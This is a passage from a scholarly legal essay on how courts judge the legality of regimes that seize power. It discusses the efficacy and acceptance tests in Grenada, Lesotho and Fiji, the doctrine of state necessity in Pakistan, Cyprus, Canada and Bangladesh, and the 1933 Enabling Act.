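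Bishop's government had ruled for four and a half years. Haynes found that it met the first two conditions but that the evidence of popular support was insufficient. It failed this condition because it had never held an election, though it might well have won one. Haynes did not find that it was unpopular, and the trial judge had thought that most people welcomed the 1979 revolution.

Haynes argued that legality should depend on the people's approval because political sovereignty lies with them. But courts don't require this of other constitutions. Grenada's own constitution of 1973 took effect as a British order, and the judges did not ask whether a majority had supported it. One answer is that a lawful government inherits its title, while someone who breaks the constitution has to find a new one and can fairly be made to prove it. This seems to me a good reason for the third condition,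 but it does not support the fourth, under which an undemocratic government could never become lawful even if nearly everyone accepted it.

Haynes's refusal had little practical effect, because all three judges agreed that necessity made the court valid for the time being, so it could try the accused. One of his two colleagues, Justice Liverpool, thought Bishop's government had become lawful. Bishop was dead, so no ruler could punish the judges for denying that his government had been lawful.

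### Lesotho: the same test with the fear left in

In 1970, Lesotho's prime minister, Chief Leabua Jonathan, lost the country's first general election after independence. He then seized control and ruled until the army overthrew him in 1986. The King then took over law-making, acting on the advice of a Military Council. In *Mokotso v King Moshoeshoe II*, reported in 1989, Chief Justice Cullinan had to decide whether the new government was lawful.

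Parts of Cullinan's judgment sound stricter than Haynes's. He put the burden of proof on the new regime and said there should be a presumption of irregularity against it. But he then reasoned that people will resist an unpopular regime, and that the first two conditions will not be met until they stop. In his view, if they eventually give in, even unwillingly, the regime is entitled to recognition, though unwilling people would take longer to form the "habit of obedience". He therefore dropped the third and fourth conditions and kept the first two, that the government is firmly established without opposition and that most people behave in conformity with it.

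He assumed that unwilling people always resist, but they don't when the police are efficient. Under his version, a usurper who frightens people gets the same result as a popular one but has to wait longer.

The judge had some evidence of popular approval, since crowds had celebrated in the streets at the news of the coup. He also relied on the Attorney-General's affidavit and on facts he considered too well known to need proof. He remarked that the applicant had offered no evidence of discontent, which is hard to reconcile with placing the burden of proof on the government. The crowds may have been celebrating Jonathan's fall more than the arrival of a Military Council. In 1990 the army overthrew the government that the coup had installed, and in *Makenete v Lekhanya* the Lesotho courts found its successor lawful too.

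In that second case, Justice Ackermann of the Lesotho Court of Appeal said that Haynes's extra conditions could not be reconciled with the facts of history. He described a scale. At one end is a regime that people have accepted voluntarily for so long that a court must take account of it, and at the other is a usurper whose hold is too weak to count as success. For cases in between, he thought judges must scrutinise all the circumstances and not let any isolated fact decide the outcome. This is sensible, but it doesn't help a judge in such cases decide how much obedience is enough when there is no evidence that people obey willingly.

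### Fiji, 2001: the government has to prove it

Fiji's judges applied the test to a government still in office. In 1997 both houses of parliament unanimously adopted a constitution, after a commission had taken submissions around the country. After the first election under it, in May 1999, Mahendra Chaudhry became Fiji's first prime minister of Indian descent. Politics had long divided indigenous Fijians from the descendants of Indian labourers.

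On 19 May 2000 gunmen led by George Speight, who said he was defending indigenous rights, stormed parliament and took Chaudhry and most of his cabinet hostage. Ten days later the commander of the armed forces, Commodore Frank Bainimarama, announced that he had abrogated the constitution. In July he set up an Interim Civilian Government with Laisenia Qarase as prime minister. Speight released the last hostages that month, but Chaudhry did not return to office.

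Chandrika Prasad, a farmer, asked the High Court at Lautoka to declare that the constitution was still in force. Justice Anthony Gates did so on 15 November 2000. He reasoned that Bainimarama had acted from necessity and had not really wanted to end the constitution, which therefore revived when the crisis passed. The government appealed. The appeal judges had affidavits from Bainimarama showing that he had wanted to end the constitution, so they had to decide whether he had succeeded.

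Their judgment of 1 March 2001 set out the test for Fiji:

- The new government must prove its case, to a high civil standard.
- It must be established, with no rival. A rival need not be armed, and an elected government willing to resume office counts.
- People must be obeying it out of acceptance and support, and not from coercion or fear.
- Longer control makes acceptance more likely, and elections are powerful evidence of it.
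- The court assesses all this as of the date of its hearing.

The judges left out Haynes's fourth condition because they thought oppression bears on a regime's legitimacy, not its legality. They also declined to require a usurper to respect human rights treaties.

The Fijian judges said everyday compliance proved hardly anything, since a new regime usually keeps most of the old law and typically takes away electoral rights and personal freedoms. Civil servants in the tax and land offices had worked normally throughout the crisis because nobody needed to tell them what to do. Evidence of this kind had satisfied Hogan in Seychelles.

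The government offered little else. Its witnesses were almost all officials, and Bainimarama swore, without giving supporting facts, that most people accepted the administration. Prasad's side filed five volumes of affidavits from trade unions, religious societies, women's groups and lawyers, including a Hindu organisation that claimed 200,000 members. Chaudhry's coalition said it was ready to govern and still had at least 44 of the 71 seats in the lower house, and its members had brought two lawsuits of their own. The judges also considered how popular the 1997 constitution was, reasoning that people content with it were unlikely to have acquiesced in its abolition.

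This evidence was limited because officers of campaigning organisations are not a representative sample of the population, and nobody had surveyed indigenous Fijians, on whose behalf Speight claimed to act. If Prasad had been required to prove that Fijians rejected the government, the outcome would have been less certain. But the burden of proof was on the government, and the judges held that it had failed to prove acquiescence, so the 1997 constitution remained in force.

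The government's counsel had promised that if the government lost, it would use its best endeavours to promote a return to constitutional legality. According to a later judgment of the same court, published online by PacLII, Chaudhry sent the acting president, Ratu Josefa Iloilo, a request to recall parliament with a petition from 46 members. Iloilo did not act on it. The Great Council of Chiefs, a body of indigenous leaders, made Iloilo president on 13 March. He then dismissed Chaudhry, although the constitution allowed this only if a prime minister had lost the confidence of the lower house. A caretaker prime minister held office for a day, advised Iloilo to dissolve parliament and resigned. Iloilo then appointed Qarase, whose party won the most seats at a general election in August.

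So the constitution survived, but the elected government it should have protected lost power. Still, five months after losing in court, the people in power had stopped claiming to rule by decree and had faced the voters, which is more than most judgments against a sitting regime have achieved.

### Fiji, 2009: a ruling that the government would not accept

On 5 December 2006 Bainimarama carried out another coup, against Qarase. A month later he handed executive authority back to Iloilo, who endorsed what he had done and appointed him prime minister. They said they were acting under the 1997 constitution and the president's reserve powers. When Qarase sued, nobody argued that a new legal order had replaced the old one, so the judges had no reason to consider whether the public accepted one.

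The Court of Appeal ruled for Qarase on 9 April 2009. It held that the constitution strictly limited the president's power to dismiss a prime minister, and that the dismissal, the dissolution of parliament and Bainimarama's appointment were all unlawful. But the judges did not reinstate Qarase. They said that his loyalty to the constitution had come late in his career, and that they could not ignore more than two years of interim government. They suggested that the president appoint an independent caretaker to call elections.

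Even here, the usurper's two years in power had weakened his opponent's claim to be reinstated, though they had not given the usurper a lawful title.

In a separate ruling the same day in *Qarase v Bainimarama* (2009), the Fiji Court of Appeal gave the government leave to appeal to the Supreme Court. It did not suspend its orders in the meantime, according to RNZ's *Fiji interim regime, now declared unlawful, plans to appeal its demise* (2009). The government never pursued the appeal. On 10 April Iloilo issued one decree abrogating the constitution and another dismissing every judge and magistrate. A further decree re-established the courts a few days later.

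Bainimarama had said that he was upholding the constitution, so the judges could hold him to it. Once they did, the constitution was no longer useful to him. In 2001 the regime had voluntarily submitted to the court's judgment and had a political route back to office if it lost, whereas complying in 2009 would have meant giving up power to a caretaker.

### Fiji, 2025: recognition with conditions

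The government ruled by decree for four more years. It appointed a constitutional commission under the Kenyan scholar Yash Ghai, rejected the commission's draft, and wrote its own. After about a month of consultation, it brought the new constitution into force by decree on 6 September 2013. Bainimarama's party, FijiFirst, won elections under that constitution in 2014 and 2018 and narrowly lost in 2022. He then handed power peacefully to Sitiveni Rabuka, who had led the two coups of 1987.

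Rabuka's government wanted to make the constitution easier to amend. In March 2025 its bill failed in parliament by one vote, according to International IDEA's *Supreme Court of Fiji's Advisory Opinion on the amendment provisions* (2025). The cabinet then asked the Supreme Court whether the amendment rules were binding and whether the 1997 constitution was still in force.

The court's power to give advisory opinions came from the 2013 constitution, so the six judges first had to decide whether that constitution was law. They found the authority to decide this in the common law, which Britain brought to Fiji after the chiefs ceded the islands in 1874, and which had continued through every coup since. In their view, the common law includes a "rule of recognition" by which judges identify the constitution they must apply. Judges seldom have reason to mention the rule unless someone overthrows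 one constitution and proclaims another. Because the rule comes from outside both constitutions, a court can use it to choose between them.

This reasoning answers a puzzle that Munir did not solve when he said that a revolution strips judges of their old authority and yet ruled on the revolution. It also let the Fijian judges deal with a clause in the 2013 constitution that forbade courts to question the decrees that had created it, because the clause could not bind them until they had recognised the constitution. Their rule differs somewhat from Hart's because it is a legal rule whose criteria judges can develop, rather than a practice that officials share. The judges' argument also depends on the view, which Finnis holds, that old law outlives the power that made it, since the common law reached Fiji under a colonial legal order that no longer exists.

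Drawing on the 2001 test, the judges listed these factors:

- whether government operates effectively under the new constitution;
- how far people obey it and the laws made under it;
- how long it has lasted;
- whether there have been popular elections under it;
- how far people have arranged their affairs in reliance on it;
- the risk of disorder if the court refuses to recognise it.

The 2025 court added three more considerations: whether the constitution is consistent with the democratic values in its preamble, how well it protects the rights in treaties that Fiji has joined, and whether the people can amend it. The 2001 court had refused to make human rights treaties a requirement, but the 2025 court made them one consideration among many. It also called broad acceptance a key factor and said that acquiescence could be enough.

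On these criteria the judges had no doubt about efficacy, but they found acceptance harder to establish. They cited evidence of "thuggish behaviour" to deter opposition and restrictions on the news media, and doubted whether Bainimarama's government had enough support to be lawful in the years just after 2009. They held that the government and the 2013 constitution had enough support from the 2014 election at the latest, because parliaments elected since 2014 had passed more than 400 statutes, and judges and other officials had taken office under the constitution and sworn to uphold it. The 1997 constitution had been unlawfully abrogated, they said, but the 2013 one was now "legally effective".

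Fraenkel (2025), in *The sad death of Fiji's 1997 Constitution*, argues that the judges had little choice, because without the 2013 constitution they had no power to answer the cabinet. That is true of the advisory questions, and it made refusal awkward. But the judges could have found that they had no jurisdiction, which they said would follow if they did not recognise the 2013 constitution. That would have left the status of the 1997 constitution to be settled in another case.

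### The clauses that the court would not accept

The 2013 constitution required any amendment to be supported by three-quarters of all members of parliament (42 of 55) and then by three-quarters of all registered voters in a referendum. Election turnout was 71.9 per cent in 2018 and 68.3 per cent in 2022, so at those levels an amendment would have failed even if everyone who voted had supported it. Another clause forbade any weakening of the amendment rules.

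The government's lawyers asked the court to strike out enough of the amendment rules for parliament to amend the constitution by an ordinary act. Counsel for the Fiji Law Society argued that the court must recognise a constitution as a whole or not at all, since judges who picked out clauses would be rewriting it. The judges rejected both positions. They refused to recognise the ban on changing those rules, and reduced the required parliamentary majority to two-thirds, in line with Fiji's earlier constitutions. They kept the referendum, which the failed bill would have abolished, but required only a majority of those voting.

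They based this on the right of peoples to self-determination in international law and on the constitution's commitment to democracy. They also noted that the drafters had demanded a level of consent they never sought for their own text.

The court called this partly a "remedial interpretation", but reading "three quarters" as "two thirds" stretches the word "interpretation". The decision is easier to defend as a refusal to recognise the amendment clauses. Yet those clauses were effective by any ordinary measure, since five months earlier the government had lost its bill under them and accepted the defeat. Control and obedience alone would have made them law, so the judges must have been applying a democratic standard of their own, at least to constitutions that a usurper has imposed.

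Dias had suggested that Rhodesia's judges could have bargained with the regime over the terms of recognition. The Fijian judges did impose terms, but only after the constitution's makers had left office, and at the request of a government that wanted it changed. They left in place the clauses that protect participants in past coups from prosecution and lawsuits. They acknowledged that such protection may encourage further coups, but thought it had probably been a precondition for the return to elections, and noted that Fiji's constitutions had contained similar clauses since 1990.

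### Measuring acceptance under censorship

When a government bans protest, public silence doesn't show whether people accept its rule or are afraid to oppose it. Fiji's judges rightly took this into account in 2001. Emergency rules at the time prevented large meetings. Officials had withdrawn a permit for a peace rally less than 48 hours before it was due to start, and had forbidden civil servants to wear blue in support of a return to parliamentary democracy. The judges said that these restrictions made it almost impossible for the government to prove real acquiescence. Because the government carried the burden of proof, this counted against it.

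The 2025 court was less careful about this. In discussing efficacy, it said there was no evidence of resistance after the April 2009 judgment. APSNet's *Fiji political developments* (2009) lists new Public Emergency Regulations issued on 10 April, the day of the abrogation. The Citizens' Constitutional Forum, which had given evidence for Prasad, objected publicly in its newsletter, *Tutaka* (2009), calling the "purported abrogation" unfortunate and insisting that the constitution could be changed only through its own procedures. Criticism in a newsletter is not resistance, and the court did express doubts when it discussed acceptance. But an absence of resistance under emergency rule should carry no weight in assessing either efficacy or acceptance.

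The court avoided this problem by relying on evidence from later elections, when people could speak more freely. In 2014 turnout was 84.6 per cent, and FijiFirst won 59 per cent of the vote against 28 per cent for SODELPA, a party that promised to restore the 1997 constitution. International observers called the election credible despite some restrictions. This is much better evidence of acceptance than the absence of protest, but it is still indirect. Nobody voted on the constitution itself, and a voter could like the government's record on roads and schools and still want the old constitution back. SODELPA's share rose to nearly 40 per cent in 2018. One lawyer argued that high turnout showed acceptance, and the court seemed to agree. By that reasoning, the fall in turnout at the next two elections should have counted against acceptance.

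Unity Fiji, a small party, asked the court to hear evidence at a trial before deciding whether people had accepted the constitution. The proposal had merit. The judges in 2001 had volumes of competing affidavits, whereas those in 2025 relied mostly on official records and election results, in an advisory case heard over three days. Sixteen years on, witnesses might have been able to say what they had been afraid to say in 2009. A trial could also have examined the awkward fact that Rabuka's own party, which was governing under the 2013 constitution, had asked the court to declare it invalid. Politicians may work within a constitution they do not accept because they have no other way to hold office.

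### Whether the usurper won by waiting

Bainimarama lost in court in 2009, dismissed the judges and stayed in power, and later judges recognised his constitution. Kant and Chung (2025) warn in *Keeping the Frame, Opening the Door* that recognition exposes the judges to the accusation of "sanitising" a constitution with undemocratic origins. Officers planning a coup might also conclude that time spent in power after removing the judges will later count in their favour.

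The Supreme Court said that too low a threshold would leave lawful governments exposed to repeated coups, and it refused to adopt the one used in Dosso. Recognition, it said, depends on what has happened since the seizure and does not make the seizure lawful. A constitution imposed by decree has a weaker claim to be enforced in full than one adopted democratically, so its makers cannot count on the courts to protect clauses that prevent the people from changing it.

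This is only a partial answer, because although Bainimarama lost his amendment rules, he had governed for sixteen years and kept his immunity. The court could have taken the route Pakistan's judges took in 1972, declaring the old constitution still in force while condoning most of what had been done since. That worked in Pakistan for a regime that had lasted thirty-three months. In Fiji it would have revived an upper house and ethnic voting rolls after sixteen years, and cast doubt on three elections, to punish a man no longer in power.

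A stricter court might refuse to count any period in which the usurper had prevented judges from hearing a challenge. Fiji's constitution still banned challenges in 2025, so under that rule no time would have counted, even after a change of government. A more workable rule would count time from the first election that the usurper could have lost. According to the observers, that was the 2014 election, almost eight years after the coup. Bainimarama lost the 2022 election and left office.

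## State necessity

A court that relies on state necessity holds that the old constitution is still the law, but that officials may depart from it for a time because obeying it would bring down the state or its legal order. The judges who recognised Fiji's 2013 constitution, by contrast, accepted that it had replaced the old one. Under necessity a prisoner keeps his constitutional right to liberty, whereas under the doctrine of efficacy he loses it along with the old constitution. The jailer must therefore show that the emergency required his detention, and the right returns in full when the emergency ends.

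Peftinas also distinguishes necessity from ordinary emergency powers. Many constitutions let a government suspend some rights in wartime, and a government that uses such a clause is obeying the constitution. Officials need the doctrine of necessity only when no clause covers their situation.

### Pakistan in 1955: validating void laws

Pakistan had no constitution of its own when it became independent in 1947. Two British statutes served as its basic law while a Constituent Assembly drafted a permanent constitution and amended those statutes. The Assembly passed 46 constitutional acts in seven years without the assent of the Governor-General, the Crown's representative, because it thought his assent was not required. In 1954 the Governor-General, Ghulam Muhammad, dissolved the Assembly when it was about to produce a constitution that reduced his powers. The Assembly's president sued and won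 in the provincial court.

On appeal, the Federal Court, then the country's highest, held that the act empowering courts to hear such a suit was void because it had not received assent. By the same reasoning, the other 45 acts were void, along with the statutes and institutions that rested on them. Ghulam Muhammad tried to revive most of the acts by ordinance. The court ruled that he could not, because only a constituent assembly could make constitutional law, and he had dissolved the only one. He then asked the judges for an advisory opinion on whether the law offered any remedy.

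By three votes to two, they answered that necessity could. Chief Justice Munir, who would decide Dosso three years later, wrote the main opinion and set limits:

- The power belonged to the head of state, who had a duty to prevent the state's collapse.
- It covered only what the emergency required, so he could not use it for unrelated changes to the constitution.
- It lasted only until a new Constituent Assembly could decide which of the laws to keep.

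Munir cited an odd collection of precedents, including Britain's seizure of private property in the First World War and the irregular parliaments that gave the throne to Charles II and William III. Another was the trial of the men who deposed the governor of Madras, in which Lord Mansfield said that extreme necessity would be a defence. Justice Cornelius, dissenting, replied that powers based on necessity generally affected the persons and property of individuals and did not extend to rewriting constitutional instruments.

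Munir's limits were sensible, and Pakistan needed valid laws, but Ghulam Muhammad had largely caused the emergency himself. His government had raised the point about assent to defeat the Assembly's lawsuit, and he had dissolved the only body that could have repaired the damage.

### Four conditions from Cyprus

The 1960 constitution of Cyprus shared power between Greek Cypriots, about 77 per cent of the population, and Turkish Cypriots, about 18 per cent. Each of the two highest courts needed judges from both communities and a neutral president, and nobody could fill a vacancy on the constitutional court without the Turkish Cypriot Vice-President. The constitution also forbade amending its basic articles. The neutral president of the constitutional court resigned in May 1963, and the court heard no cases for the next fourteen months. After fighting broke out in December, the Vice-President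 and the Turkish Cypriot members of parliament stopped taking part, and in 1964 the neutral president of the other court left too. That July the remaining members of parliament passed a law that set up a single Supreme Court to do the work of both and let any judge try any case regardless of community.

Four Turkish Cypriots soon challenged that law. The authorities had caught them in the Kyrenia mountains with loaded rifles, and the Attorney-General appealed after a district judge granted them bail. Their lawyer objected that the new court had no legal existence. The Attorney-General replied that, if so, it could not rule on the objection either. The judges held that a court must decide every question in a case before it, including whether the court itself lawfully exists.

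In the Supreme Court of Cyprus' *The Attorney-General of the Republic v. Mustafa Ibrahim and Others* (1964), Justice Josephides read necessity into the constitution as an implied exception. He set four conditions, and said that judges must check them:

- There is an imperative and inevitable necessity, or the circumstances are exceptional.
- No other remedy is available.
- The measure is proportionate to the necessity.
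- The measure is temporary and lasts no longer than the exceptional circumstances.

Josephides found that the new court met them. The government could either deviate from the constitution or let the courts stop working, and the law provided a substitute for the old courts only while they could not sit, without abolishing them. He declined to approve the rest of the law in advance, and left for another case questions such as whether it had also been necessary to change the council that oversaw the judges.

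Josephides's reasoning was weaker on the lower courts. Both sides agreed that the Turkish Cypriot district judges had gone back to work in June, a month before the law passed. He answered that whatever had kept them away might do so again. That risk was a reason to prepare a measure, but it hardly showed that the measure was already inevitable.

The condition that measures be temporary has proved the hardest to apply, because the island is still divided. In 1986 the court refused to let parliament lower the voting age because it saw no pressing need. In 1992 its judges split five to five over an amendment on family law, which therefore stood. In 1997 the court accepted another amendment on the understanding that it would lapse when the emergency ended, unless parliament then passed it properly. Peftinas counts nine further amendments since 1989, none of them to a basic article. These legally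 temporary amendments have no known end date.

### A province without a lawful legislature

Canada's Supreme Court faced the same problem in 1985, though there had been no violence. The statute that made Manitoba a province in 1870 required it to publish its laws in English and French. In 1890 the legislature stopped using French, and it ignored local judges who ruled this unlawful. The question reached the Supreme Court after a motorist named Bilodeau argued that his speeding charge rested on an English-only statute. The Court held that every English-only law was invalid. Those laws had enlarged the legislature from 24 members to 57, given women the vote and lowered the voting age to 18, so it was doubtful whether Manitoba had a lawful legislature to pass them again.

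The judges kept the invalid laws in force for the minimum time needed to translate, re-enact and publish them, a period they later extended. Measured against the Cypriot conditions, this succeeds:

- Without the laws, Manitoba would have had no valid rules on contracts, property or its own courts.
- The judges looked for other remedies, such as the rule that protects the past acts of officials who lack proper authority, and found them too narrow.
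- The order gave nobody any new power, and all new statutes had to be in both languages.
- It had an end that the legislature could bring about by doing what the constitution required.

The judges preferred to call their reasoning an application of the rule of law, partly because the court itself supplied the remedy. Peftinas finds no real difference between this reasoning and necessity.

Grenada's appeal judges used the doctrine almost as narrowly when they let the murder trial go ahead. Haynes added the conditions that a measure must not impair citizens' just rights under the constitution, and that its sole effect and intention must not be to strengthen the revolution.

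Suppose a general says riots have made a fair vote impossible, dismisses the government and suspends elections. The riots may be real, which would satisfy the first condition. But he has to show that no other measure would work, such as using the constitution's emergency powers, deploying soldiers under civilian orders, or briefly postponing the vote. He must also explain why he needs to make laws on every subject to keep polling stations safe. The court can only take his word on the last condition, because he decides when the country is calm enough to vote, and that decision would end his rule.

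### Zia and Musharraf

In 1977, Pakistan's judges accepted the assurances of the army chief, General Zia-ul-Haq, after he seized power. The opposition had accused Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto of rigging that March's election, and months of deadly protests followed. On 5 July Zia imposed martial law, dissolved the legislatures and promised elections in October. He said he was holding parts of the 1973 constitution "in abeyance", not abolishing it. In September he detained Bhutto and ten colleagues, and Bhutto's wife, Nusrat, petitioned the Supreme Court.

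In *Begum Nusrat Bhutto v. Chief of Army Staff and Federation of Pakistan* (1977), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Pakistan ruled against Bhutto. Eight of them declined to apply Kelsen's theory because they considered a temporary change with a limited purpose a "constitutional deviation", not a revolution. In their view, the constitution was still the supreme law, and necessity excused the departure from it.

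The judges then listed what Zia could do. They took much of the list from Asma Jilani, where Rahman had set out the categories of a fallen usurper's acts that courts could condone, and turned those categories into powers for a ruler in office. They added powers to amend the constitution and to take any measure that served the declared aims of martial law, and they left out Rahman's refusal to condone acts that entrenched the usurper.

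The court held that judges could review everything Zia did, whatever his orders said. But it upheld his suspension of the right to enforce fundamental rights, so the detainees got no relief. It said it had validated the takeover partly because of his "solemn pledge" to hold elections, which it expected him to keep, but it declined to set a timetable. The judges ruled on 10 November, after the promised month had passed without a vote.

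Bhutto was hanged in 1979. In 1981 Zia took away the power of review that the judges had reserved for themselves. He held no general election until 1985, and he stayed in power until he died in 1988, eleven years after the coup.

By the court's own account, Bhutto had offered fresh elections and talks with the opposition had stalled over nine or ten remaining points, so the takeover failed the second condition. Peftinas adds that Pakistan had working institutions with a duty to deal with the crisis, and that Munir had confined the power to the head of state, which Zia was not. One judge, Qaisar Khan, reached the court's result with more candid reasoning, saying that courts must always enforce the laws of whichever government is actually in control. This comes close to the doctrine of efficacy.

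After General Pervez Musharraf seized power in October 1999, the judges tried to be stricter. In *Syed Zafar Ali Shah and others v. General Pervez Musharraf* (2000), the Supreme Court of Pakistan validated the coup as necessary but gave him three years from the date of the coup to hold elections. He could amend the constitution only where it offered no way to achieve his declared aims. According to Dawn, one judge, Justice Siddiqui, took this to mean that Musharraf could not make permanent amendments. The court also barred him from changing the constitution's "salient features", which were judicial independence, federalism and a parliamentary system with Islamic provisions.

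Musharraf met the deadline by holding elections in October 2002, but by then he had issued amendments that gave the president power to dissolve parliament. Lawyers asked the Supreme Court of Pakistan to strike these down for breaching the 2000 ruling. The court refused in 2005, reasoning, according to Peftinas, that the salient features could evolve. The deadline was easier to enforce than the limits on amendment because everyone could see whether Musharraf had met it, while enforcing the limits required judges to confront him over each one.

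### Pakistan's courts turn against the doctrine

In November 2007 Musharraf declared an emergency and removed many judges, including Chief Justice Iftikhar Chaudhry. The remaining judges upheld these actions as "inevitable" to prevent "chaos and anarchy", as JURIST's *Pakistan high court upholds emergency declaration, ouster of judges* (2008) reported. Musharraf resigned in August 2008, and Chaudhry returned to office in March 2009. On 31 July 2009 he and thirteen colleagues overturned the ruling that had upheld the emergency. They declared the emergency and its accompanying orders unconstitutional and void from the start, according to Courting the Law's *How the Lawyers’ Movement Reshaped the SHCBA Verdict*.

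Chaudhry said that the decision had ended the doctrine and ruled out unconstitutional regimes in future (Pakistan Link, *SC has buried doctrine of necessity*, 2011). There are reasons to discount this. He was ruling on his own removal by a president who had already lost power, and he had sat on the bench that validated Musharraf's coup in 2000. The 2009 court also did not immediately cancel the ordinances that the emergency had kept in force past their constitutional time limit. It restarted the time limit so that parliament and the provincial assemblies could decide which to keep, much as Canada's judges had done for Manitoba.

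Pakistanis still use the word "necessity" loosely. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld a constitutional amendment that let military courts try civilians accused of terrorism, and a former president of its bar association said the court had "just upheld the doctrine of necessity". *Law and war*, in The Friday Times, found little connection between the ruling and the doctrine. In the strict sense that is right, because parliament had passed the amendment by the lawful procedure.

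### Bangladesh's interim government

Mass protests drove Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina out of Bangladesh on 5 August 2024, and the president dissolved parliament the next day. Bangladesh had abolished its system of neutral caretaker governments in 2011, so the constitution did not say who should govern until an election. The president asked the Appellate Division, the upper chamber of the Supreme Court, for an advisory opinion. The judges replied that the urgent need to fill a constitutional vacuum allowed him to appoint a chief adviser and other advisers to run the executive. On 8 August he swore in the economist Muhammad Yunus as chief adviser.

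The lawyer Mohsen Rashid challenged the formation of this government. The High Court rejected his petition in January 2025, relying on both the advisory opinion and the will of the people, and the Appellate Division left that ruling in place in December. The judges thus used popular acceptance to support an argument from necessity.

Yunus had a much stronger case for necessity than Zia, because the vacuum was real and he had not been in the government whose collapse caused it. But the constitution required an election within ninety days of the dissolution of parliament, the opinion set no deadline, and the election was not held until February 2026. Yunus's government used the time for reforms that many Bangladeshis wanted, but an urgent need for someone to run the ministries does not obviously justify eighteen months in office.

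### A middle path, and who made the emergency

The best argument for necessity is that the alternatives are worse. Peftinas points out that governments in real emergencies act first and look for a doctrine afterwards, so courts do not prevent unconstitutional acts by refusing to recognise one. Without the doctrine, a judge must either void everything, which would have been unworkable in Manitoba, or accept a new order with unlimited power. Necessity lets the judge uphold an act temporarily and within limits. Nigeria's Supreme Court used it this way in 1970 when it struck down a decree that confiscated people's assets. It held that the army had taken over in 1966 as a temporary measure and that the constitution still applied except where necessity displaced it.

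Mahmud argues that the doctrine does not apply to coups, and the Pakistani cases support him. A general can allow or encourage disorder, then claim that he must take power to end it. Once he has removed the government and dissolved parliament, the country needs someone to issue a budget and pay the police, and only he can do it. A court that considers only the situation after the coup will therefore always find necessity. The special court that tried Musharraf in 2019 blamed the judges who first adopted the doctrine for the coups that followed.

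Peftinas attributes the problem to the way judges have justified the doctrine. If necessity is a law above the constitution, anyone can override a limit on it by showing that breaking the limit is also necessary. The ban on amendments, the requirement that the head of state act and the time limit can all be overridden this way, and in Pakistan the first two were.

He proposes to base the doctrine on equity, Aristotle's idea that a general rule needs correcting in cases its makers did not foresee. Thomas Aquinas imagined a besieged city whose law keeps the gates shut for everyone's safety. If the city's defenders are outside with the enemy behind them, opening the gates serves the law's purpose. On this view, the officials who set up the new court in Cyprus were applying the constitution, because a rule that divides power between two communities presupposes a working state.

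On this view, the constitution is the source of the power, so nobody can use the power to suspend, abolish or change the constitution, however great the necessity, and each measure must help to restore its normal operation. Peftinas would also confine the doctrine to deadlock, where following the constitution has paralysed an essential institution or voided an essential part of the law. The 1955 reference, Ibrahim and Manitoba meet this test. Riots do not create such a deadlock, however serious they are, so by this test the rulings for Zia and Musharraf were wrong.

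The proposal would exclude most coups, but its test is whether there is a deadlock, regardless of who caused it. A ruler could meet that test by dissolving parliament and then pleading that nobody can pass laws, roughly as Ghulam Muhammad did in 1954. An added rule that nobody may gain power from a deadlock he caused would help. It would still allow the Manitoba judgment, because the legislature had caused the crisis by ignoring the constitution for ninety-five years but gained no power from the ruling and had to translate many laws. Under such a rule, Pakistan's judges could have saved the 46 acts in 1955 on condition that the dissolved Assembly returned to vote on them.

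## Seizures of power through constitutional forms

Zia and Musharraf openly broke the constitution and needed judges to excuse them. A ruler who controls enough votes in parliament can avoid this by having his party amend the constitution, through its own amendment procedure, until it no longer limits him. He can then claim to have obeyed the law throughout. In April 1933 the German jurist Heinrich Triepel called Hitler's takeover a "legal revolution". The phrase describes a fundamental transfer of power that follows, or appears to follow, the constitution's own rules.

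Kelsen defined a revolution as a change that the constitution does not provide for, so his definition excludes a seizure of power that follows constitutional rules, such as a lawful vote to abolish elections. If a ruler's party keeps to the amendment rules, even his latest decree derives its authority from the old constitution, and lawyers have no reason to presuppose a new basic norm. Officially there is no new legal order, so nobody asks a court whether one is valid, and judges never reach the tests of efficacy, popular acceptance or necessity. If the ruler only appears to keep to the rules, he has made a revolution in Kelsen's sense, but someone has to find the breach.

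### The Enabling Act

In 1930 Hitler swore before Germany's highest court that his party would seek power only by constitutional means. *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (Schneider 1953), a history of the law that gave Hitler power to legislate, reports that Hitler later explained this as a way to avoid trouble with the army. President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor on 30 January 1933. Hitler then wanted an enabling act, a statute that lets the cabinet make law without parliament. Parliament had passed two much narrower enabling acts in 1923. In 1932 it passed only five statutes, while the president issued sixty emergency decrees.

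Under Article 76 of the Weimar constitution of 1919, a constitutional amendment needed two-thirds of the members of the Reichstag, the elected chamber, to be present, and two-thirds of those present to vote for it. The government got there in these steps:

- **28 February.** The day after a fire at the Reichstag building, Hindenburg signed an emergency decree suspending basic rights. It also let the national government take over the powers of any state that failed to keep order. The government put commissioners in charge of the states that the Nazis did not yet control.
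- **5 March.** Hitler's coalition won 340 of the 647 seats. This was a majority, but well short of two-thirds. The Communists won 81 seats, but the authorities arrested most of their deputies and barred them all from the chamber.
- **23 March, before the debate.** The government feared a boycott, since 432 deputies had to be present. The Reichstag therefore changed its procedure so that deputies who stayed away without an excuse counted as present, and its Nazi president, Hermann Göring, decided who was excused. The Catholic Centre Party voted for this, reasoning that others would decide whether it altered the constitution.
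- **23 March, the vote.** The act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats against. It let the cabinet make laws for four years, including laws that departed from the constitution.
- **That evening.** The Reichsrat, the chamber of the state governments, raised no objection. The Nazis by then controlled every state government. Hindenburg signed the act the next day.

The Enabling Act of 1933 protected the president's powers and the Reichstag and Reichsrat as institutions. It was supposed to lapse if another government replaced the existing one. Within four months the cabinet had banned every party except the Nazis. It abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934, and that August it merged the presidency with Hitler's office. A Reichstag of Nazi deputies renewed the act in 1937 and 1939. When it ran out in May 1943, Hitler extended it by decree.

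### Was it valid?

The case for the Enabling Act's validity rests on the text of Article 76 and on the vote count. Gerhard Anschütz, who wrote the leading commentary on the Weimar constitution, held that Article 76 allowed any amendment, even one abolishing democracy, and most lawyers of the period agreed. The 538 deputies present exceeded the quorum of 432, and the act needed 359 of their votes. It received 444, which would have been enough for a two-thirds majority even if all 109 absent deputies had voted against it.

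Opponents answer that the government had no lawful power to exclude elected deputies, and that those who attended feared arrest. Schneider accepts that the exclusion was unlawful, but thinks lawyers in 1933 would have asked only whether enough members were present. The validity of the Reichsrat's consent was also doubtful. A court had ruled in 1932 that Prussia's votes there belonged to its deposed government, and a presidential decree overrode that ruling in February 1933.

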